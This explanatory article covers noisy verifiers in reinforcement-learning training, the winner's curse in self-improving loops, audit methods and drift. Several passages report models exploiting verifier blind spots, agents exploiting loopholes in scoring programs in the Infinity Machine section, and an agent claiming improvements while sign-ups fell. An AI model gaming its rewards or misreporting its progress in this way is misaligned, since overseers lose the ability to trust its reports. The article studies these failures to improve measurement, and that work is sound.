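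Real verifiers have blind spots like this. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges such as GPT-4o accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers instead. A rule may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, and in one maths dataset, more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right.

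Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B using language models as verifiers, which predicted whether each piece of code would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, its score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while its rewards from the verifier kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the model exploiting a blind spot in the verifier, but each result comes from one run, and the researchers didn't identify a specific trick.

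Both verifiers accepted over 90% of the right answers they checked. The smaller verifier also accepted more wrong answers than the larger one, so a low false-negative rate does not guarantee useful rewards.

Whether a model exploits an error also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, says that a model can't benefit from an error if it is too weak to produce the answers that trigger it. A verifier that was safe for training one model may therefore fail with a more capable one. The review also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a faulty verifier in a test where Qwen models of similar size did not.

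### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows *a* and *b*, the software can allow for them. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they should. But applying this correction before GRPO's normalization would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any fixed shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the usual advantages.

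Their "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It gives accepted answers a weight of *b* and rejected ones a weight of *b* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones. This version is also less sensitive to poor estimates, because it doesn't divide by a number that may be close to zero.

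The software estimates *b* during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 800 answers and rejects 1,000, and the model rechecks 100 of the rejected answers and judges 20 of them right. The sample is a tenth of the rejections, so the checker has probably rejected about 200 right answers in total. If all 800 accepted answers were right, there were about 1,000 right answers altogether, and *b* is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

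Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on four small models. The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
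| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

The correction raised results with the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Training on the language-model judge's rewards gave worse results than training on the checker's for every model, and Llama scored lower than it had before training.

Another of their experiments deliberately broke the formula's assumptions. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats, but 45% of those in riskier formats such as decimals. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same question. Although *a* + *b* never exceeded 0.65, training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. A sum below 1 therefore does not guarantee that training will help when errors are systematic, although a correction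 worked in this case.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that a model could improve even when the rewards had nothing to do with its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

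According to the formula, a model should learn nothing from coin-toss rewards, because *a* + *b* = 1. One explanation for why they can still help involves clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a single update can change the probability of each word. Once a word's probability has risen past the limit, further upward pushes have no effect but downward ones still do, so random pushes no longer cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that this imbalance strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happen to help Qwen with maths.

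*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen, found none for Llama, and attributed the difference to contaminated data. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. The prompt format also lowered Qwen's score before training, which made later gains look larger.

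*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly disagrees with both accounts. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and its authors believe their training data wasn't contaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but seldom uses. On any of these accounts, a rising score after training on random rewards isn't evidence that the model has learned from those rewards. Running the same test with both correct and random rewards works as a shuffled-feedback control for training.

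Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged a related result from Shao and colleagues, who had trained a model on a supposedly entirely wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original software had failed to recognise equivalent ways of writing the same answer. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data after a fuller check with GPT-5 and human reviewers.

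When trained on the remaining answers, which were truly wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that any benefit came from learning the format. The wrong answers came from Qwen itself, so they were easy for it to repeat, and it received more than twice as much reward during training as with the correct answers.

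Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for teaching models to write database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Kang is also affiliated with Bridgewater AIA Labs, which partly sponsored the research.

The rebuttal is convincing about wrong answer keys, but it doesn't directly test coin-toss rewards. The closest experiment used random numbers as the answer key, which made the model worse than before training. A random number almost never matches the model's answer, so the model rarely earns a reward, whereas a coin toss rewards half of all answers.

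### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by type of error.

| Study | Task | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Programming | New random flips of whole groups, 20% | 0.6 points below clean training |
| Rad and colleagues | Programming | New random flips of single answers, *a* = 20%, *b* = 10% | 2.2 points below clean training |
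| Cai and colleagues | Maths | Fixed errors that depend on the answer's format | 2.7 points below the untrained model |
| Zhu and Kang | Maths | Wrong answer key for every question | 9.0% below clean training on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | 5.7–12.1% below clean training |

With random flips, a question that is scored wrongly once will probably be scored correctly the next time, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang argue that the random-flip experiments are a poor model of practice, because most real verifiers apply fixed rules. Plesner and colleagues likewise say that their main experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

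This difference also helps to explain why Cai and colleagues' correction worked in their own tests but brought no consistent benefit in Zhu and Kang's. When half the questions have a wrong key, the overall false-negative rate is about 50%, but the rate is 100% on those questions and near 0% on the rest. On a question with a wrong key, *a* + *b* is at least 1, so wrong answers are at least as likely to be rewarded as right ones. A correction based on the overall rate can't identify those questions. In the format experiment, right answers were still more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones in every format, so there was a signal to recover.

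The experiments also differ in their models and amount of training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves with rewards that don't help Llama, so a result from that model alone is weak evidence about others. All but the database test used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at finding wrong answers that a verifier accepts.

An operator therefore needs more than a single error rate. If the verifier accepts 5% of 200 hand-checked wrong answers, the operator can estimate the false-positive rate to within about 3 percentage points. Sorting the verifier's mistakes by question type and answer format shows whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in particular ones. Because the model's answers change as it learns, the operator has to repeat the check during training, ideally with a second method that the rewards don't depend on. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the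 small verifier, the model scored highest on the real tests at step 39, and training continued for more than 200 steps after that.

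## Deciding whether a self-improving system should keep a change

Training on rewards adjusts a model's weights a little at a time, but a system that rewrites its own instructions or code has to either keep or discard each edit. In the common procedure, called greedy acceptance, the system proposes several edits, scores each one on a small set of test items (the selection set), and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. It then starts again from the version it kept. The system also logs the winning edit's selection score as its progress, but that score is usually too high because of the winner's curse.

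### How much the best score overstates an edit

Suppose a language model sorts bank customers' messages by topic, following a written instruction. In each round it writes four new versions of the instruction and tests them on 16 messages with known topics. If a new version changes whether the answer is right for about 10% of messages, the noise in its measured effect over *n* messages is about √(0.10/*n*), which is 8 percentage points for 16 messages and 2 for 256.

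Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how much this noise inflates the winner's score. If the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation of *s* and the noise is *e*, the measured effects have a variance of *s*² + *e*², and only the share *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of it is real. The highest of four draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so

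measured lead of the winner = 1.03 × √(*s*² + *e*²)

real lead of the winner = measured lead × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

Both are leads over the average edit, and the difference between them is the winner's curse. The table shows this calculation for edits whose true effects vary by 2 points.

| | 16 messages | 256 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 points | 2 points |
| Share of the variance that is real | 6% | 50% |
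| Winner's measured lead | 8.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Winner's real lead | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Overstatement | 8.0 points | 1.5 points |

Sixteen times as many messages cut the overstatement by about four fifths and triple the real gain from choosing.

An edit can be better than the average edit and still be worse than the current version. If the average edit makes the system 5 points worse, the edit that scores best on 16 messages will appear about 3.5 points better than the current version but actually be 4.5 points worse. The edit that scores best on 256 messages will appear about 2 points worse, so the system will usually reject it.

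The table's figures hold only if the four errors are independent. But the system compares all four edits with the same current version on the same messages, so the errors are partly shared. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only about half of the noise variance was specific to each edit. Shared error shifts all four scores equally, so it can't change which edit wins, though it can change whether the winner appears to beat the current version. If half the variance is shared, the overstatement on 16 messages falls from 8.0 points to 5.5.

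### Twenty rounds on the same selection set

Hu and Tang tested all this on small open Qwen models that rewrote their own one-sentence instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths). In some runs, they also scored every edit on 600 items that the system never used to choose edits. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. When the system used 16 items to select a rewrite, between 1% and 51% of the top scorer's measured lead was real.

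For their main study, they fixed the hypotheses and tests in writing before the first run. Each run had 20 rounds of four edits and used the same selection set throughout. The table shows averages, in percentage points, over eight runs with greedy acceptance.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
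|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |

The labels 1.5B and 7B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A crude calculation gives errors of about this size. If 80 edits are all exactly as good as the starting instruction and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.4 standard deviations too high. That is 19 points when the standard deviation is 8 points, and 5 points when it is 2.

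A larger selection set clearly led to better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K the difference of 1.6 points was well within the variation between runs, and on Banking77 there was little real improvement to find at either size. A more accurate score doesn't help much if the system isn't proposing good edits.

A bigger set does not always beat a longer search, either. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, with a newer Qwen model. With 16 items, its score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. The instructions it found were still as good as those it found with 256 items, because both versions had the same budget of test runs and the smaller set left room for about ten times as many proposals. MIPROv2, another such program, chose from largely the same proposals with either set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to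 11.4 points.

### Reusing the same test items

Reusing the same messages inflates the final score because that score includes the luck of every edit the system has kept. An inflated score is also harder to beat. If 8 points of the current version's score come from luck on these particular messages, an equally good rewrite will tend to score lower unless it is lucky on the same ones. Greedy acceptance may therefore become stricter as the run goes on, even though the rule stays the same. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but later edits were also worse, so they can't say how many real improvements it blocked.

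Drawing fresh items every round removes lock-in but not the winner's curse. Suppose every edit lowers real accuracy by 2 points and the noise is 8 points. With four edits and independent errors, at least one will appear to beat the current version 87% of the time. The system would lose about 1.7 points of real accuracy a round, yet it would log a gain each time it kept an edit. Hu and Tang tried fresh items in only one setting, over three runs, and the final gain was no higher than without them.

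Statisticians have found ways to keep one test set reliable over more uses. The best known is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. The system scores a change on its own working items, and separate software scores it on hidden ones. If the two scores roughly agree, the software reports only the working score. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. The system learns so little about the hidden items that it can't easily tailor its changes to them. Another method, the Ladder, reports a new best score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

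These methods suit large test sets better than small ones. Even with 64 hidden messages, the noise in the example above is 4 points, so any useful threshold would hide most of the gains in question. Reusing a test set may also do less harm than the theory allows for. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) that studies of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and of Kaggle's machine-learning contests found less overfitting than the worst case predicts. This is reassuring for large test sets like ImageNet's, which has tens of thousands of images, but less so for a loop that reuses 16 items.

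### Stricter acceptance rules

The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before keeping an edit, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a betting rule for doing so. The software starts with a stake of 1. On each item where exactly one of the two versions is right, it bets half its current stake on the new version, so the stake grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. The software keeps the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds even if the software checks the stake after every item and stops early.

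The guarantee covers each edit separately, so a run that tries 100 useless edits could keep up to five on average. ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a selection set of 40 maths problems. In one experiment, no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. In another, ZayxShawn planted a harmful sentence in the instruction, so deleting it would bring a large gain. An edit counted as false if it brought no improvement on 120 separate problems.

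| Experiment | Model | Edits kept per run, greedy | False edits, greedy | Edits kept per run, PACE | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain available | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| No gain available | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No gain available | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One large gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
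| One large gain | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |

When there was nothing to gain, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE and two other statistical rules each kept fewer than one per run. The effect on accuracy is much less clear, because the first three rows come from three runs each and the 3B model lost no accuracy despite keeping 13 useless edits. False edits are still worth avoiding when they don't reduce accuracy, because they waste computing and make a system harder to follow.

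Hu and Tang found no such benefit from strict rules. With 16 items, they tried three alternatives to greedy acceptance:

- A standard significance test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model.
- Choosing an edit on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, averaged over all four settings.
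- A rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below it.

The last two differences are small enough to be chance, but neither rule shows any sign of helping.

The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the right threshold depends on how good the proposed edits are. Hu and Tang show that, with independent errors, a single decision goes best if the system demands

minimum measured gain = average harm of an edit × *e*²/*s*²

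If edits are neutral on average, the minimum is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule. If edits do 1 point of harm on average and their true effects vary by 2 points, the minimum is 16 points when the noise is 8 and 1 point when the noise is 2. If no edit can help, the system should reject them all. No edit could help in ZayxShawn's first experiment, so any rule that almost never accepts an edit would have looked good there.

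On TREC, the first edits in the 1.5B model's pilot runs raised the score by 5.6 points on average, and later ones lowered it by 9.4. The system should therefore accept edits readily at first and become much stricter afterwards. A fixed significance test is equally strict throughout. On 16 items, an edit can pass only if it gets at least five more items right than the current version, a measured gain of 31 points. In the eight runs with the 7B model, the test accepted one edit, while greedy acceptance kept 19.

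PACE is stricter still, because the stake can't reach 20 without at least eight more wins than losses. On its 40 problems, that is a measured gain of at least 20 points if each problem counts once. The planted gains were far larger. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful.

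Lock-in probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Greedy acceptance kept only about two edits per run in Hu and Tang's study with 16 items. Their software scored each instruction once and stored the result, so a lucky score remained the score to beat. ZayxShawn's models gave varying answers, so a version with a lucky score in one round could score lower when retested, and the next edit could then beat it by chance.

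An operator who expects few real improvements, or for whom a bad edit would do serious harm, has good reason to use a strict rule. Where large early gains are likely, a strict rule on a tiny selection set will block most of them. The pilot-calibrated rule was meant to combine the advantages of strict and lenient rules but failed, perhaps because a short pilot gives a poor estimate of how good the edits will be. On GSM8K, where the rule did worst, the estimate came from a single run.

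### Checking the final gain on untouched items

Whatever the acceptance rule, an operator can measure the real gain at the end. The audit that Hu and Tang recommend is simple:

1. Before the run, set aside 64 items. The system must not use them to choose edits, and it must not see them as examples of its mistakes.
2. After the run, score the starting version and the final version on all 64.
3. Report the difference and its standard error alongside the gain on the selection set.

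This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a run with 16 selection items uses to score its edits. Hu and Tang compared it with other estimates over 151 such runs, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-set score | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Audit on 16 items | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 64 items | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
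| Audit on 128 items | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The gain measured from the logs averaged 17 points, while the real gain averaged about 6. The 64-item audit removes this bias, but its typical error is nearly as large as the average real gain. It is accurate enough to reveal that a claimed gain of 17 points is false, but determining whether a gain of 3 points is real takes several hundred items.

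The audit works only if its 64 items aren't used to choose the system. If an operator keeps rerunning the system and auditing it until the result looks better, the items have become a second selection set. Duplicates can also undermine the separation between the audit items and the rest of the data. Hu and Tang later found that 12 of their 600 held-out TREC questions also appeared word for word among the remaining items. Removing them barely changed the results, but duplicates could distort the results of a small audit set more.

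### Agents that grade their own work

An audit also needs a trustworthy way of marking the answers. Many agents work on tasks without an answer key and judge for themselves whether a change has helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent built on a leading commercial model edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program that the agent could not access simulated the visitors. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

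The researchers varied who decided whether to keep each change. Every arrangement had three runs of six rounds, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decides | Useless or harmful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

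In one run where the agent decided which changes to keep, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, mainly through a clear button and fewer steps. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing features. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the log listed six improvements in a row.

The stronger model did better than the agent but still kept some bad changes and rejected some good ones. The files it read showed that a testimonial made the page longer, but not how visitors would react. When the researchers switched to a task with a written checklist, which included requirements such as a form and exactly three steps, the same model made no mistakes. The earlier mistakes therefore came mostly from missing information, and a more capable model reading the same files would probably not have fixed the problem.

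The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator scored every change without noise. The rule kept a change only if that score rose, so no change it kept could lower the score. Real sign-ups vary from day to day, so a loop that selects on them is subject to the winner's curse. The simulator's measure of success was also narrow. It rewarded the agent for removing email verification, but the stronger model rejected that change because it would attract unverified accounts, and many website owners would agree.

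Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that better engineering cannot produce an automatic judge that never errs, at least for programs in general. They construct an edit that runs the judge on the edit itself, then works badly if the judge accepts it and well if the judge rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A judge that rejects everything never accepts a bad edit, but it also blocks every improvement.

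Limits on running time and on the number of edits make a perfect search possible again, but it is perfect only as measured by the test score. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of edits that each raise the test score and lower true quality. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real systems come close to them.

### Audits of claimed gains

Measurement problems can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own answers and ran an untrained copy through the same tests as a control. When they judged each of 200 maths problems by a single answer, the untrained copy seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between one test and the next. Its answers were supposed to be repeatable, but they changed slightly depending on which other requests the server was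 handling.

A more elaborate measure counted the hard competition problems that a model solved at least once after failing all 128 earlier attempts. It also failed, because the untrained copy "newly solved" 7 of 25. With better statistics and more tests of the untrained model, Xu and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's answers brought real gains on 8 to 11 of 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Three forms of self-training did so on only 0 to 2. Other studies can add this control with little extra work, since many already test the untrained model several times.

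A change can also seem to help only because the self-improving system used more computing. Letting the original model make more attempts may work just as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested systems that rewrite an agent's harness, the code and instructions around the language model. The results depended heavily on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rewriting the harness did no better than using a similar amount of computing for extra attempts, and the improvements carried over poorly to new tasks. But rewriting the harness beat a search with the same computing budget by 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games.

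Task order matters for agents that learn by keeping notes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined two such methods with repeated runs. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of improving by the expected 1.5%. If an agent receives tasks in a helpful order, its progress may be due to that order.

Published studies often lack the checks that would catch these problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results. A smaller sample coded by a person gave lower figures, 45% and 14%. Repeated runs matter because a single good result from a noisy process may be a lucky one that researchers chose to report.

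### An AI research loop

The Infinity Machine (Ganesan, 2026) is a loop built largely around research problems whose answers a program can check exactly. Agents write and run their own search code for up to an hour, and each new agent starts from an earlier solution with a good score. The agents see a public score, but where a task has hidden test data, a separate score on that data determines which results count.

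Ganesan reports running the system on fourteen problems in six days, for about $180 in model fees. It beat the published record on four open problems in quantum information. One result is a 44-gate quantum circuit that finishes in 6 steps, while the best published 44-gate circuit needed 8. The winner's curse doesn't apply to this result, because counting the gates again gives the same answer. A search for planets in noisy telescope data produced one unconfirmed candidate.

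Exact scoring didn't prevent other mistakes. Agents exploited loopholes in lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In three further runs, agents also chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and each run only tied the existing record. One of those scoring programs ranked worse solutions above better ones. The error got past software tests on known cases, a second agent that tried to break the program, and a third that independently checked the final answer.

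The system can also edit its own instructions and tools. It keeps an edit only if performance on two sets of tasks falls by no more than 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and costs rise by no more than half. Only one edit reached this test, and it failed because it raised costs too much. The tolerance allows for noise, but it would also let real losses build up. Ten edits that each lower performance by 0.02 could all pass and together lower it by 0.2, unless someone also compares the latest version with the original. Ganesan, who works alone, says that changes made by hand were decisive for several results, so the discoveries are much more evidence about agents searching under human guidance than about self-improvement.

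### Small experiments and frontier systems

The winner's curse applies to any system that keeps the best of several noisy scores, including the largest commercial systems, though the size of the effect in those is unknown. ZayxShawn used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Hu and Tang used models with at most 27 billion. Both papers studied edits to written instructions, and neither tested systems that rewrite large programs or design their own training.

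Frontier systems could do better or worse than these small loops. Their scores may be noisier, because long agent tasks vary in outcome and are expensive enough that a developer may have only a few dozen. But a more capable system may propose edits that differ more in quality. If true effects vary by 8 points instead of 2, and the noise is still 8, the top-scoring of four edits has a real lead of 5.8 points instead of 0.5. Developers can also review edits by hand and compare several kinds of test, which none of the small loops did.

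Experiments with stronger models offer only weak evidence that real improvements get scarcer as the starting point gets better, which would make a noisy selection set more damaging. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the edits for the 1.5B model, the real gain on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but after the first round only 9% of its rewrites were improvements. When a newer model started from an already competent instruction, with 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 in the four planned runs of each, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. But these tasks may simply have had little left to gain from rewording an instruction.

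None of the experiments on these loops tested whether a system gets better at improving itself, the claim that matters most for forecasts of rapid AI progress. Testing it requires giving an early and a late version of the improving system the same starting point and budget, then comparing what each produces on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's survey includes 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, and 4 of them made that comparison.

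## Learning where outcomes drift, react to the system or have rare extremes

Most of the methods described so far assume that a recipe has one true score, and that enough measurements will give a close estimate of it. This assumption fails when the score changes over time, when the system's own actions change it, or when the average depends on results too rare to show up in the data. All three can look like ordinary noise in a log, but they need different tests and remedies.

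| Source of trouble | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Flour goes stale | Measure a reference sample regularly | Correct the readings, discount old data, test the best options again |
| Reaction | A published forecast draws a crowd | Vary the forecast at random and see whether the outcome follows | Estimate the reaction and allow for it |
| Rare extremes | One trial in 100 brings a huge loss | Compare the number of trials with how rare the loss could be | Limit the loss |

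### Correcting for drift

The operator can use the baking robot's daily reference loaves to correct the scores of other recipes for drift. If the reference averaged 60 points in the first month and 54 this week, a new recipe that scores 62 this week would have scored about 68 in the first month. With noise of 10 points in each loaf's score, a correction based on one reference loaf this week is typically off by 10 points, and one based on ten loaves by about 3.

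Adding 6 points to everything makes sense only if the drift affects all recipes equally. If stale flour lowers scores by 10 points for wet doughs and 2 for dry ones, a correction based on a single reference recipe will be wrong for one type of dough, so it helps to have a wet reference and a dry one.

The right response also depends on whether the instrument or the bread has changed. If a steel block under the height gauge gives a new reading, the gauge has drifted, and the operator can subtract the difference. If the block's reading is steady but the reference loaves are getting shorter, the bread has changed. A different recipe may now be best, so the robot has to test the leading recipes again.

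Without a reference sample, an operator can still give old results less weight. A common method multiplies each result's weight by a fixed factor *λ* for every day of its age. With one result a day,

noise in the average = *σ*√((1 − *λ*)/(1 + *λ*))

lag = daily drift × *λ*/(1 − *λ*)

The table uses noise of 10 points and a true score that falls by 0.2 points a day.

| Daily factor *λ* | Noise | Lag | Typical total error |
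|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.8 | 3.3 points | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.9 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.95 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.98 | 1.0 point | 9.8 points | 9.9 points |

A factor near 0.9 works best here. A lower factor works better when outcomes drift faster, and a higher one when results are noisier, so the operator needs a rough estimate of both drift and noise.

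Discounting suits slow drift, but a running total called a CUSUM works better for sudden changes, such as those caused by a bad sack of flour. Each day, the software adds the number of points by which the reference loaf falls short of its usual 60, subtracts an allowance of 5, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. The software raises an alarm when the total reaches 50. If the true score suddenly falls by 10 points, the total grows by about 5 a day and the alarm comes after about ten days. A fall of 5 points takes about 38 days to detect. With no change, a false alarm occurs roughly once in 900 days. After a real alarm, the operator can discard or discount the results from before the change.

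### Updating a model in new conditions

Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested how well loops cope with conditions their model has never seen. The study used six public tables of experiments in microfluidics, where liquids flow through very narrow channels and form droplets or tiny fatty particles. Zhang withheld each of 107 groups of results in turn, such as everything from one device or laboratory, and trained a model on the rest of that table. The loop then had to find a setting in the withheld group that gave a particle size within 10% of a target.

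| Procedure | Average measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Use the model without updating it | 3.79 |
| Measure two random settings, then search, updating after each result | 3.31 |
| Search at once, updating after each result | 2.80 |
| Search with a model trained on all the group's results | 1.23 |

Zhang then made every reading in the withheld group 20% too high or too low. Searching immediately with updates still beat measuring two random settings first. The averages in the table come from runs without this error, which a model that never updates would struggle with. If readings are 20% too high and the target reading is 120 micrometres, the model picks a setting it predicts will give 120, but the instrument reads 144. A model that updates can learn about the error from its first result.

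The error was constant from the start of each run, so the study tested miscalibration rather than drift during a run. It also ran entirely offline, using the stored tables in place of an instrument.

How quickly a model recovers depends on what has changed. Within 20 new measurements, updating brought the model's error back near the level seen in development in 94% of the groups with new chemistry, but in only 40% of those with a new device. The 94% falls to 27% under a strict rule that doesn't count a model as recovered just because its error is smaller than the variation between replicates. The model's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow for data from other publications. In one table, intervals meant to contain 90% of results contained 55% of those data, compared with 91% in familiar conditions.

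### When a forecast changes its own outcome

Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of self-influencing forecasts in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose a dance club publishes a forecast of how many people will come each week, and people are more likely to come if they expect a crowd:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

Each week, the club's software uses the latest attendance as its next forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of refitting "repeated risk minimization". The table also shows what happens if the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

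| Week | Forecast, factor 0.5 | Outcome | Forecast, factor 1.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With a factor of 0.5, the forecast's distance from 20 halves every week, so the forecast settles at 20, where it causes exactly the attendance it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. With a factor of 1.2, the only forecast that would come true is −50, and each weekly refit moves the forecast further from −50 until something outside the formula, such as the size of the hall, stops the growth.

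For models in general, refitting converges if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

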